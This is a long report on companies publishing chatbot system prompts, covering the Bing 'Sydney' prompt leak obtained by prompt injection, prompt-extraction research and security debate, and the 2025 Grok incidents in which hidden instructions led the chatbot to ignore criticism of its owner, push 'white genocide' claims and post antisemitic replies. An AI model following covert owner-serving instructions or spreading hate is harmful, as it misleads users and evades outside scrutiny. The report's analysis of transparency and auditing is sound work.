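# Publishing the system prompts of deployed AI chatbots

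## What a system prompt does, and how Anthropic came to publish Claude's in 2024

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator of a chatbot places before the user's first message. It typically gives the chatbot a name, today's date, a tone and some rules for awkward subjects. Most users never see it. In the early years of commercial chatbots, companies kept their system prompts private, and outsiders learned of them mainly through leaks. On 26 August 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the system prompts of its Claude apps and promised to log later changes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing those of its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Supporters of the practice want outsiders to be able to check what a company has instructed its chatbot to do. How useful this is depends on how much a few paragraphs of instructions can change a chatbot's answers.

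### How a system prompt works

A language model takes in a text and produces a likely continuation, a word or part of a word at a time. When somebody types a question into a chatbot, the company's software puts the system prompt, which the user doesn't see, at the top of that text, adds the conversation so far and runs the model on the whole. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, compares this to improvised theatre, where actors accept a partner's premise and build on it; here, the system prompt supplies the premise.

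Developers also train their models to give this text priority over what users type. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking in which the model's developer comes first, then any business that builds a product on the model, then the user. Models still often fail to follow complicated constraints, particularly in long conversations, so a system prompt strongly influences the answers but does not guarantee them.

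Take an invented example, the chatbot of a garden centre:

> You are the assistant of Northgate Garden Centre. Today is 14 November. Answer in two sentences at most. Suggest only plants that customers can put in the ground this month.

When a customer asks what to plant, the model follows the prompt and answers with two sentences about tulip bulbs and bare-root roses. Without the prompt, it would probably produce a long list for all four seasons and ask where the customer lives. If the manager replaces the last line with "Suggest Northgate's own products whenever you can," the model answers the same question by recommending Northgate bulb compost, and the customer sees nothing on the screen that explains why.

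Editing a system prompt takes minutes, and every conversation that starts afterwards uses the new text. Changing the model itself requires further training, which takes weeks of preparing examples, computing and testing. In a thread reproduced in *What makes Claude Claude?* (Carrigan, 2024), Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell gave two reasons for having system prompts: they let the company adjust behaviour until the next round of training, and they supply "live" information such as the date. *Claude's System Prompt* (Breunig, 2025) gives an example of such information from a later version, a line stating that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Claude could not have learned this in training, because the same prompt put the end of its knowledge at October 2024.

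In a December 2024 note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Askell describes writing a good prompt as a loop. The writer collects messages on which the model behaves badly and finds wording that corrects the behavior. The writer then looks for other messages to which the model misapplies that wording, revises it, and repeats the process with a larger set of tests.

The system prompt is easy to confuse with several related things. Anthropic publishes the general section of Claude's system prompt, which this report calls the core prompt, without the blocks it adds for tools and features. Those blocks include tool descriptions, which list the tools a model can use, such as web search, and explain how to call them. Training happens before any of this text is used. It changes the model's numerical weights, so its effects persist whatever the prompt contains. A model specification,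 such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a document in which a company states the values and behaviour it is trying to train into its models. The case for publishing model specifications is separate.

*Position is Power* offers experimental evidence that a line in the system prompt can bias answers. The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash-8B from Google. They chose 50 demographic descriptors, including religions, political opinions, ethnicities and health conditions. Each model wrote a 200-word description of every group for a reader from every group. Sometimes the system prompt identified the reader's group ("You are talking to" a Christian, for example), and sometimes the user's message did ("I am" a Christian).

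A sentiment classifier scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers took the difference between the highest and lowest scores across readers, then averaged these differences. A large average means that a model's description of a group depends heavily on who is reading. The researchers then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts, so zero would mean the placement made no difference. The result was almost zero for GPT-4o mini (−0.003), 0.062 for Gemini Flash-8B, 0.127 for GPT-4o, 0.197 for Gemini Pro, 0.227 for Claude Haiku and 0.335 for Claude Sonnet. In each company's pair, the larger model had the larger result. When the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, Claude Sonnet described centrists as people who in reality "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user's message gave this information instead,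 the model wrote a bland paragraph about people who draw on ideas from left and right.

Neumann and colleagues also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as who should receive an organ transplant first. In every model but Claude Haiku, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message. When the researchers only hinted at the identity, through likes and habits, the larger models' rankings moved further when the hints were in the user's message.

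The comparison is less clean than the paper's title suggests, because the system prompt that named the reader also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. Some of the gap may therefore come from that instruction rather than from position. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves and had no access to the developers' own. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of position, and no evidence that any company's real prompt is biased. It does show that two sentences in a system prompt that users cannot see are enough to skew what a model writes about other people.

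### Leaks, and one early disclosure

Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. By the next day, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had got it to print its instructions by prompt injection, which means typing a message that the model treats as overriding the operator's text. Willison (2023) posted an extract on 9 February. Microsoft had given the chatbot the internal alias "Sydney" and instructed it not to disclose the name. Microsoft also instructed it not to write jokes, poems or stories for influential politicians or heads of state, and to decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

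The instructions were neither confidential nor permanent. BGR reported within days that Microsoft had confirmed the leaked prompt as real. After the chatbot threatened several users and declared its love to a *New York Times* reporter, the company rewrote the instructions to make it end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and refuse to discuss sentience. The phrase remained in use, however. *Position is Power* quotes the words "confidential and permanent" from a system prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggested to business customers.

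Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024, and users soon found it inserting a range of ethnicities and genders into historical scenes where they made no sense. Google paused the generation of pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published on 23 February, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, explained what had gone wrong and conceded that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive".

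Conor Grogan, a crypto investor, extracted what looked like the instructions behind them. According to a *Guardian* article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, they directed Gemini to specify different genders and ethnicities in any picture of people "if I forgot to do so", and not to reveal the guidelines. That meant the chatbot was rewriting users' requests before drawing anything. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* noted that ChatGPT had done the same with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, and that there are fair reasons to do it, since a chatbot with a global audience rarely knows whom its user expects to see.

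The *Guardian* also cautioned that Gemini might have made the text up. The same doubt applies to leaked prompts in general. A model can invent a plausible system prompt, and outsiders have no original to compare it with, so an unconfirmed leak is useful evidence but not proof. Microsoft had removed the doubt about Sydney's prompt by confirming it.

In March 2024, within days of the release of Claude 3, Askell posted the model's system prompt on X and explained it line by line. The prompt was only about 200 words long. Her explanations are more informative than the prompt because they describe the faults that each line was meant to correct. Anthropic had found Claude somewhat more likely to refuse tasks involving right-wing views than left-wing ones, even when both were within ordinary political debate. The company therefore added an instruction to help with views that many people hold, even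 if Claude "personally disagrees", and to follow up with broader perspectives. That line could make the model too even-handed about views outside ordinary debate, so Anthropic added another to correct for it. This was an example, in a live product, of the misapplied wording described in Askell's loop. A further line addressed Claude's tendency to miss harmful stereotypes about majority groups.

The prompt ended with an instruction not to mention its contents unless they were relevant to the question. Carrigan reports that Askell said the instruction was meant to stop Claude from bringing them up at every opportunity, not to keep them secret, since "it's trivial to extract the system prompt".

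Willison (2024), in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, was pleased to see a company proudly document its prompt instead of hiding it. The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* hypothesized that the model's apparent self-awareness came from a single line of the prompt. But the disclosure was one thread by one employee, Askell, about one version of the prompt, and she did not expect the prompt to stay the same for long.

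### The release notes of 26 August 2024

Anthropic began disclosing the prompts regularly that summer. Alex Albert, its head of developer relations, announced on X that the company's documentation now had a section for system prompts, and that Anthropic would "log changes we make to the default system prompts" for the Claude website and mobile apps. Willison (2024) recorded in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the first batch covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt was dated 12 July 2024, about six weeks before publication.

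Albert also wrote in his post, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* reproduces, that the system prompt does not affect the API, the interface developers use to include Claude in their own software. Those developers write their own system prompts, so Anthropic's page does not show the instructions Claude follows in, for example, another company's help desk.

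Willison picked out lines from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt, used in Claude's own apps, that were clearly meant to correct bad habits, such as a ban on opening an answer with "Certainly". Another is an instruction to work through mathematics and logic problems step by step before answering. Anthropic also instructed Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind" and never to identify a person from a photograph. Willison noted that this wording implies the model might be better at recognising faces than it appears, and wondered whether developers using the API would find that it is. Users who had only seen Claude fail to recognise a face could not have known whether it was unable to or had been told not to.

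Readers could also compare the new text with the one Askell had posted in March. In the Claude 3 prompt, Anthropic asked for "objective information" on controversial topics and for a discussion of broader perspectives after any one-sided piece of writing. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt, it asked for "clear information", told the model not to claim that it was presenting objective facts, and left the broader perspectives out of the passage. Anyone with both versions could see that Anthropic had made editorial decisions about how a widely used product handles politics, though it gave no reasons for them in the prompt.

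Much of the reception was positive. VentureBeat reported that developers celebrated the move and that observers saw a new standard of transparency, but noted that the model's weights, source code and training data stayed private. Commentators were more skeptical of Anthropic's motives. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Publishes the 'System Prompts' That Make Claude Tick*, described the release as part of Anthropic's "continued effort to paint itself as a more ethical, transparent AI vendor". TechCrunch also called these the first such changelogs from a major vendor and expected them to put pressure on competitors. The blog Tao of Mac called the decision a curious mix of transparency and marketing. In an interview for ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, Alastair Paterson, chief executive of the data protection firm Harmonic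 Security, interpreted it as an attempt to look more open than OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic did little to rebut this. SiliconANGLE noted that Albert offered no explanation for the change, while ITPro reported the company as saying only that publication would help developers and the public understand how the models work. The marketing explanation is probably right, if incomplete. The text is equally useful to readers whatever the company hoped to gain. The motive matters more for how long the practice will last, since a company that publishes for commercial advantage can stop when that advantage disappears.

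### Does publication help attackers?

Companies had objected to publishing system prompts on security grounds, because attackers who can read the rules can look for gaps in them and write messages that get past them. SiliconANGLE counted this among the good reasons for keeping prompts secret and wrote that Anthropic had thrown caution to the wind.

The security researchers and executives whom ITPro interviewed mostly disagreed. Vincenzo Ciancaglini, a threat researcher at the security company Trend Micro, conceded the most to the objection. He said that knowing a model's system prompt might help with some jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions. But many jailbreaks do not depend on the prompt, and a prompt injection often starts by trying to make the model disregard it, which an attacker can attempt without reading it. Peter van der Putten, who directs an AI lab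 at the software company Pegasystems and teaches at Leiden University, thought people were overrating both the importance of system prompts and the danger of releasing them. Paterson supposed that Anthropic had judged the extra risk smaller than the value of the publicity, though this is more a guess about the company's reasoning than an argument that the risk is small.

One commenter on Slashdot went further and objected to putting restrictions in a prompt at all, because models can fail to follow such instructions or misinterpret them, and users can override them. If that is right, a company needs to build its main safeguards into training or separate filters, and it reveals little by publishing the prompt. A company that relies on the exact wording of a rule risks more by publishing it, so Ciancaglini's concession still has some force in that case.

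Shaked Reiner of CyberArk Labs, another security firm, answered this objection by arguing that attackers will get hold of system prompts anyway, so publication mainly benefits ordinary users, who otherwise would not see them. Later evidence supports the claim that attackers can get the prompts. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) recovered full or nearly full system prompts from all 41 commercial models they tested.

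## The Grok incidents of 2025 and the argument for outside auditing

Supporters of publishing system prompts care less about what attackers could learn from them than about what everyone else could, especially whether a company has told its chatbot to protect its owner or promote the owner's politics. Three incidents involving xAI's chatbot Grok tested this argument in 2025. Grok answers questions in its own app and on X, Musk's social network, where users tag @grok and anyone can read the reply.

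### The edits of February and May

Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February 2025, users asked the new Grok 3 model who spread the most misinformation on X. Some had turned on the "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning before its answer. In that reasoning they found an instruction to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025). The Decoder (2025) placed the line among Grok's search instructions. A user who saw only the finished answer would have had little reason to suspect that the model had been told to disregard unwelcome evidence.

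Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the line on X. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had changed the prompt without asking anyone and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected because "users should be able to see" what it was asking Grok to do. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) preserves the text of that post, which has since disappeared from X.

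This is a poor excuse, because if it is true, one recent hire could change what a widely used chatbot told people about the company's owner without anyone checking. The episode is still encouraging for supporters of auditing, because outsiders found a self-serving instruction, and xAI admitted to it and withdrew it within days. But xAI had not yet published its prompts. Users were reading the deployed prompt through the live product, which is different from reading a copy the company chooses to post, as became clear in July.

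The next edit came on 14 May, at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, according to xAI. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that for several hours that day, people who tagged @grok on many different subjects got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* cites replies to a video of a kitten playing with water in a sink and to a question about a baseball player's salary. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) called the claims misleading and frequently debunked. It also noted that they appeared as President Trump was welcoming white South Africans as refugees, and that Musk had himself spoken of a "genocide of white farmers". Platformer pointed out that Grok had often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, which gave people a further reason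 to suspect that somebody had deliberately tried to correct it.

xAI reversed the change and explained itself on 15 May. The statement, which TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025) quotes, blamed an "unauthorised modification" that had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI made three promises. It would post Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a public record of every later edit. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Anthropic had by then been publishing Claude's prompts for almost nine months, but xAI's repository went further in one respect, since xAI included the prompts for the @grok bot as well as those for the chat assistant.

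xAI did not disclose the altered prompt or name the person responsible, and there is no sign that it has done so since. The wording that people usually quote came from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and *New York Times* columnist, posted a screenshot of a reply in which the chatbot purported to quote its instruction word for word, as Defector reported. By this account somebody had told Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to work it in "even if the query is unrelated".

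Grok's version of the prompt fits its behaviour very well, but like any unconfirmed leak it may be invented. Grok had been bringing up South Africa all day and could search X for posts about its own malfunction, so it had plenty of material to work from. Some commentators nevertheless drew conclusions from it. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) suggests that Grok's relativising of the Holocaust around the same time was a side effect of an instruction to doubt "mainstream narratives", a phrase that also appears in Grok's version. xAI could have settled whether that version was accurate by publishing the real prompt.

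An edit to the prompt is a more likely cause than new training. xAI itself referred to prompt changes in its statement. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is difficult to quickly train a model to spread one person's ideology, but that text placed before every user's message could produce this kind of crude behaviour.

### The argument of "Make The Prompt Public"

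That contrast between a quick edit and slow training is the starting point of the fullest case for publication, AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*. The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters who worry about superintelligence, and they wrote the essay just after the May incident. (They place the misinformation incident in the previous year, but it happened that February.)

They argue that anyone who wants to bias a chatbot on a controversial question, whether a rogue employee or an impulsive chief executive, will find it easiest to edit the prompt. If the prompt is public, other people will see the edit and judge the company for it. Publication therefore blocks the quickest and crudest abuses, but a patient company could still build the same bias into the model more subtly through training while complying with every rule about prompts.

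To deal with the patient company, the AI Futures Project asks for public specifications. Researchers and AI systems turn a specification into thousands of questions and answers, and the developer trains the model on good and bad examples. Publishing all of this training material would be impractical, and nobody could read it, but the specification is easy to publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic had "more or less" done so already. The group found those specifications boring, with a lot of material on what a chatbot may explain about bombs, and considered this the best possible outcome.

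The group worries about several kinds of abuse. A future Grok might steer X users towards favourable opinions of Musk too subtly for them to notice. A chatbot might respond to a sad user by recommending a branded antidepressant because its maker paid for the mention. The group also expects later struggles over who controls superhuman systems. It would then matter a great deal whether a specification tells the AI to obey the chief executive even against its ethics, or to follow the company only when orders are lawful and come through normal procedures. People could object to the first, dangerous version only if they were able to read it.

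The case for specifications is sound, but a specification is harder to check than a prompt. Outsiders can try to extract a prompt from the live product and compare it with the published one. Because they cannot extract a specification from a model's weights, they have to compare the published document with the model's behaviour instead. If a company has written that its chatbot takes no side on a question and the chatbot plainly takes one, the company has to admit a fault or change the document. Without a published specification, it can always claim that the behaviour was intended.

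DiResta, who studies online propaganda, proposed a middle course the same week. She wanted companies to publish their prompts with a version history and to disclose when they had manually adjusted a trained model in response to the news, a regulator or an executive. Such a record would cover changes too narrow to appear in a specification. xAI announced its repository as she was finishing the piece, and she added that it might be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon".

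One objection is that a company can publish one text and use another. The AI Futures Project replies that companies in every industry have reasons to lie, about car emissions or the calories in a cookie, but most are honest about most things because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. It also favors legal protection for whistleblowers, of the kind Senator Chuck Grassley had recently proposed. If a chief executive published one specification and had staff train the model on a secret one, an employee could report it, collect a reward and expose the company to a charge of securities fraud at the least.

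The threat of prosecution works better for specifications than for prompts. Training a model on a secret specification takes a team, any member of which might disclose it, whereas one person with access can edit a prompt. By xAI's own account, in both the February and May incidents, the person who edited the prompt acted without colleagues' approval. The law is also most effective against outright false statements, and a company that posts an old or partial prompt has not clearly made one, especially where no rule sets out how complete the posted text must be. For prompts, extraction by outsiders is therefore probably a stronger check than the threat of prosecution. The group also considers a chief executive who rewrites the specification after gaining control of a superintelligence. It hopes that a well-aligned system would refuse, but this assumes that the earlier training succeeded.

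Another objection is that some instructions are dangerous to publish. OpenAI might one day need to tell its model never to mention certain obscure papers on building nuclear weapons, and publishing that list could help someone trying to build one. The AI Futures Project would let companies redact such passages if they describe the redacted text and explain why the public should believe the description, for instance because independent experts have read the text and confirmed that it contains only the list.

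The proposal seems reasonable for specifications, which change slowly. The public would have to trust the reviewers instead of the company, so the reviewers must be independent and must see the text in use. They would have to review a prompt again after every edit, and an edit takes minutes. But the prompt of an ordinary consumer chatbot should rarely need a secret passage about weapons, so a large redaction in one would be a reason for suspicion.

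The AI Futures Project conceded only in a footnote that prompt transparency would be "a red herring" if, as some people had suggested, the South Africa instruction reached Grok through a peripheral tool and not through the system prompt. A chatbot like Grok reads search results, posts and other material before it answers, and a published prompt may contain none of that.

### July 2025

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". Over the holiday weekend, PolitiFact reported, xAI updated the public instructions. Outsiders noticed quickly. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, described users who connected the chatbot's more partisan answers with a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. NBC News, in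 a passage that *Grok is Made Nazi* reproduces, picked out another, which told Grok that its responses "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". (The instruction went on to require that such claims be well substantiated.)

As supporters of publication had hoped, reporters could quote the company's own text, and nobody had to trick the chatbot into revealing its instructions or rely on its account of them. But publication did not stop @grok from attacking Jews and calling itself "MechaHitler" numerous times that same Tuesday, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also praised Hitler, and xAI took it offline for a while. Someone reading the new lines might have expected a more right-wing chatbot, but would hardly have expected this behavior.

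Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted that the visible change was the cause. In *No, Grok, No*, published the next day, he quoted a user who had found the suspect line and called it "pretty innocuous". He agreed that it would be innocuous in intent if it were the only change, but thought xAI should have tested it first. He was "very confident" that adding the same line to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar. He presumed that xAI had fine-tuned the model and that the prompt changes had contributed. Another user had spotted that one of those changes removed warnings to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. A third user had seen biased answers earlier that week, while the public prompts stayed the same, and suspected the step that selects sources for Grok to read. Mowshowitz could not tell from this whether somebody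 was steering the sources or Grok was bad at choosing them.

Mowshowitz did praise the visibility of Grok's answers, though not xAI's repository. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had remarked that the incident at least took place on a social network where anyone could search for it, and Mowshowitz agreed that it was "excellent that this happened fully out in the open". But he thought Critch was generous to call Grok's purpose "truth-seeking", and wrote that the official response seemed to fail "on every possible level at once". His newsletter of 22 May, *AI #117*, has even less on publishing system prompts and does not endorse the practice either. It lists some changes to Claude 3.7's system prompt without comment, and credits Tufekci with a plausible explanation of why somebody might have altered Grok's prompt on that particular day in May.

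By 12 July the @grok account had posted xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced. The company had run ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the answers changed, and blamed three lines. One began "You tell it like it is" and described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines together led @grok to match whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

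This mechanism is believable, and it fits a report Mowshowitz passed on that Grok behaved normally in private chats while the public account went wrong. Only the public account was replying to posts. But this is still the company's diagnosis of its own failure, and outsiders could not repeat the ablations without the full prompt and the same version of the model.

Willison compared xAI's explanation with the history of the GitHub repository and found that the "tell it like it is" line had never been there. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) observed that publishing prompt changes had been xAI's main "trust us" argument after May, and concluded, "Turns out they don't publish all of them." On 8 and 9 July, people trying to understand the posts debated whether the "politically incorrect" line could have caused them, but xAI later blamed a line that they could not have found in the repository.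 The omission did more harm than publishing no prompt at all would have, because people would then at least have known that they were guessing.

Willison attributed the mismatch to a process failure. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, which he called "clearly not adequate for the job", and he urged the company to have the repository update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. This modest change would prevent accidental omissions, but it would not stop a company from deliberately withholding a line, since the company decides which files the automatic process covers. To detect that, someone has to extract the deployed prompt and compare it with the published one.

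Such a comparison can be hard to interpret, as Willison found in the same post. He had begun it with an anonymous user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, a version available only on a $300-a-month plan, had measures to stop it from revealing its system prompt. If so, xAI had abandoned Babuschkin's policy of February. Willison then corrected the post to say that the apparent refusal might have been a bug, because Grok's prompt apparently contained formatting tags that the website failed to display. In a second update he added that the text a user had since obtained from Heavy might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model could have found by searching the web. He had too little information about how Heavy produces its answers to tell whether the text was Heavy's own prompt.

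Meanwhile, users had discovered that the newly released Grok 4 looked up Musk's position before answering certain questions. Max Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* gives examples, such as asking it to say in one word whom it supported for mayor of New York. Willison told the Associated Press that one could watch it search X for what Musk had written. An instruction to defer to the owner would have explained this, and it is the kind of hidden agenda that auditors look for. On 15 July, however, xAI gave a different explanation. It said that when the model is asked what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinions, but that it is Grok 4 and xAI built it, so it searches for what the company or Musk has said. The copy of the prompt that Willison had saved on 11 July opens with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI". If xAI was right, that harmless sentence was enough to cause the searches,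 and a reader checking the prompt for bias would have passed over it.

xAI made the repair in public. Willison (2025), in a post titled *xAI*, linked to the edits on GitHub. One told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another dealt with a related fault. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web, found the jokes about the previous week and answered "MechaHitler", so xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The company later added three words to that instruction, "even when asked", and the repository recorded that change too.

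## What Claude's published prompts show and what they leave out, 2025 to 2026

Reporters read Grok's prompts because the chatbot was misbehaving in public. Claude's prompts get less attention, mainly from programmers and technology writers who go through each new version to see what Anthropic has changed. These readers have learnt a good deal about how the company corrects its models. But Anthropic publishes only the core prompt, so they have also had to work out how much they are missing.

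### The archive

In 2025, Anthropic's *System prompts* was a single long page with the changes between versions in bold. Anthropic has since replaced it with an index and a page for each model, an arrangement Willison (2026) described on 2 September in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Each model's page gives the full text of every version with its date. The page for Haiku 4.5, for example, includes the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026. Adding ".md" to a page's address produces a copy in Markdown, a plain-text format that software can read easily. Anthropic translates the headings into several languages but leaves the prompts in English.

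Anthropic announced its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is the tier above Opus, and Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) that Anthropic posted Fable 5.2's prompt on the day of release.

Anthropic revised the prompt of an older model, Opus 5, on the same date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows the new version above the previous one, of 30 October. In October the prompt listed three subjects on which Fable has extra safeguards: biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D", meaning research on language models. In November it listed only the first two. The document gives no reason for the change. Anthropic may have lifted the third safeguard, applied it to Mythos as well, or just shortened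 the sentence.

Willison has made such changes much easier to find. He copies the prompts into Git, software that records changes to files. Each family of models has one file, which contains its latest prompt. He has given each file an artificial history, with one saved change for every published version, back-dated to match Anthropic's page. GitHub can then show a diff of any two versions, which marks the lines Anthropic added and removed. A second set of files tracks individual models, because Anthropic sometimes rewrites a prompt without releasing a new model, as it did twice for Opus 4.

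A script checks for new prompts once a day and has an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, summarise the changes. Willison chose Luna partly because it is cheap, but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions, which may be influencing its opinions. He did have Claude write the code for the whole system.

### Patches and policies

Readers of the archive often assume that a rule was added to correct an earlier fault. When Claude 4 came out in 2025, Willison compared its prompt to warning signs, each of which suggests that somebody once did something very stupid. Breunig calls some lines "hot fixes", the programmers' term for patches shipped between regular releases. On this account, Anthropic drops such a rule once a later model behaves correctly without it.

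The Claude 4 prompt had a rule against opening an answer by praising the user's question. The prompt dated 9 June 2026 in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) has no such rule. Anthropic may have dropped it because training had dealt with the flattery or because the rule didn't work, and the change in the text would look the same in either case.

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, applied this reading to a newer line, which tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". He guessed that the habit had been hard to train out or that somebody had reported it too late, and advised readers to check whether the line remained in the next generation's prompt. He also thought Fable 5 wrote badly partly because its prompt discouraged bullet points without explaining why, so the model packed what were really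 bullet points into dense paragraphs. In the next version, Anthropic relaxed the rule and explained that formatting should be kept out of personal chats because it makes them feel too formal. Breunig's explanation is plausible, but he offers no test of it.

Anthropic has confirmed that some safety rules in the prompt make up for faults in the model. Its assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic said that updates to the Claude website's prompt had "largely dealt with" these problems. Its tests of Opus 5 found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the website's prompt than through the API with no system prompt. So the published prompt includes safety measures with a measurable effect, and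 developers who use the API without writing their own version of them get a somewhat less careful model.

Other rules look more like lasting policy. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, ten weeks after Opus 4.6. Willison reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic greatly expanded the section on child safety, told Claude not to give precise diet or exercise advice to users who show signs of disordered eating, and allowed it to refuse a bare yes or no on a contested question and give a longer answer instead. All three rules remained in the September prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) and in the November prompt for Opus 5, though they could still be patches for faults that Anthropic has been slow to fix through training.

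Anthropic explains in the prompt that it included the diet rule because exact numbers could encourage disordered habits, even when the user wants help setting healthier goals. For the rule on yes-or-no questions, it states only that a short answer may be inappropriate. Willison inferred that this rule was a defence against people who force a chatbot into a one-word answer and circulate the screenshot. He also noticed that Anthropic had removed the line about Donald Trump's presidency, which he attributed to the newer model's later training data.

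A few passages bear on the concern, raised by the Grok incidents, that a company will tell its chatbot what to say about politics or about the company. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Anthropic described this in Opus 5's prompt, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August. If a user asks, Claude is to confirm that the suspension happened, give a fair account without personal opinions, and point to Anthropic's own statement. That last instruction favours the company a little, though far less than telling a chatbot to ignore sources that criticise its owner, and Anthropic also tells Claude to check for newer information when it can search.

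The November prompt for Opus 5 also has detailed rules on elections. Claude should answer questions about every candidate and party with the same willingness, effort and tone. If users explain their priorities, it may name a candidate who matches those priorities, but it may not name a party or fill in the ballot. People who think these rules are too cautious or too permissive can quote the exact wording when they object.

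### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026, and its prompt differs from Fable 5's in several places. The longest additions concern copyright. Claude may not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles. The ban covers even a chorus, and it still applies when a user pastes in lines one at a time and claims to have written them. After refusing a request, Claude must also refuse reworded versions of it. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's word.

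Anthropic applied the same rule to pictures, including those Claude draws by writing code. Claude may not draw a known character, even if it changes the pose or colours. In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic, declines, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request to Fable 5.1, he got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. A model is unlikely to choose an axolotl by chance, so his test is good evidence that the published passage was part of the deployed prompt.

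Willison doubted that the timing of the lyrics rule was a coincidence. News had broken within days of it that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics. He was less sure about the rule on characters, and suggested that Fable may now draw well enough for copyright to matter. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but Anthropic doesn't explain either rule in the prompt.

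Fable 5's prompt instructed Claude to decline most specific advice on using illegal drugs, even when the user's stated purpose was to reduce harm. Fable 5.1's prompt still rules out advice on doses and combinations but lets Claude refer people to three outside websites on safer drug use. Willison ran a script over every earlier prompt on record and found no links to sites other than Anthropic's own.

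Fable 5.1's prompt also omits a paragraph from Fable 5's prompt against fostering "over-reliance on Claude". That paragraph told the model never to thank people merely for reaching out, never to ask them to keep talking, and not to keep saying it was willing to continue. Anthropic kept a separate rule that Claude should not ask users to stay when they are ready to leave.

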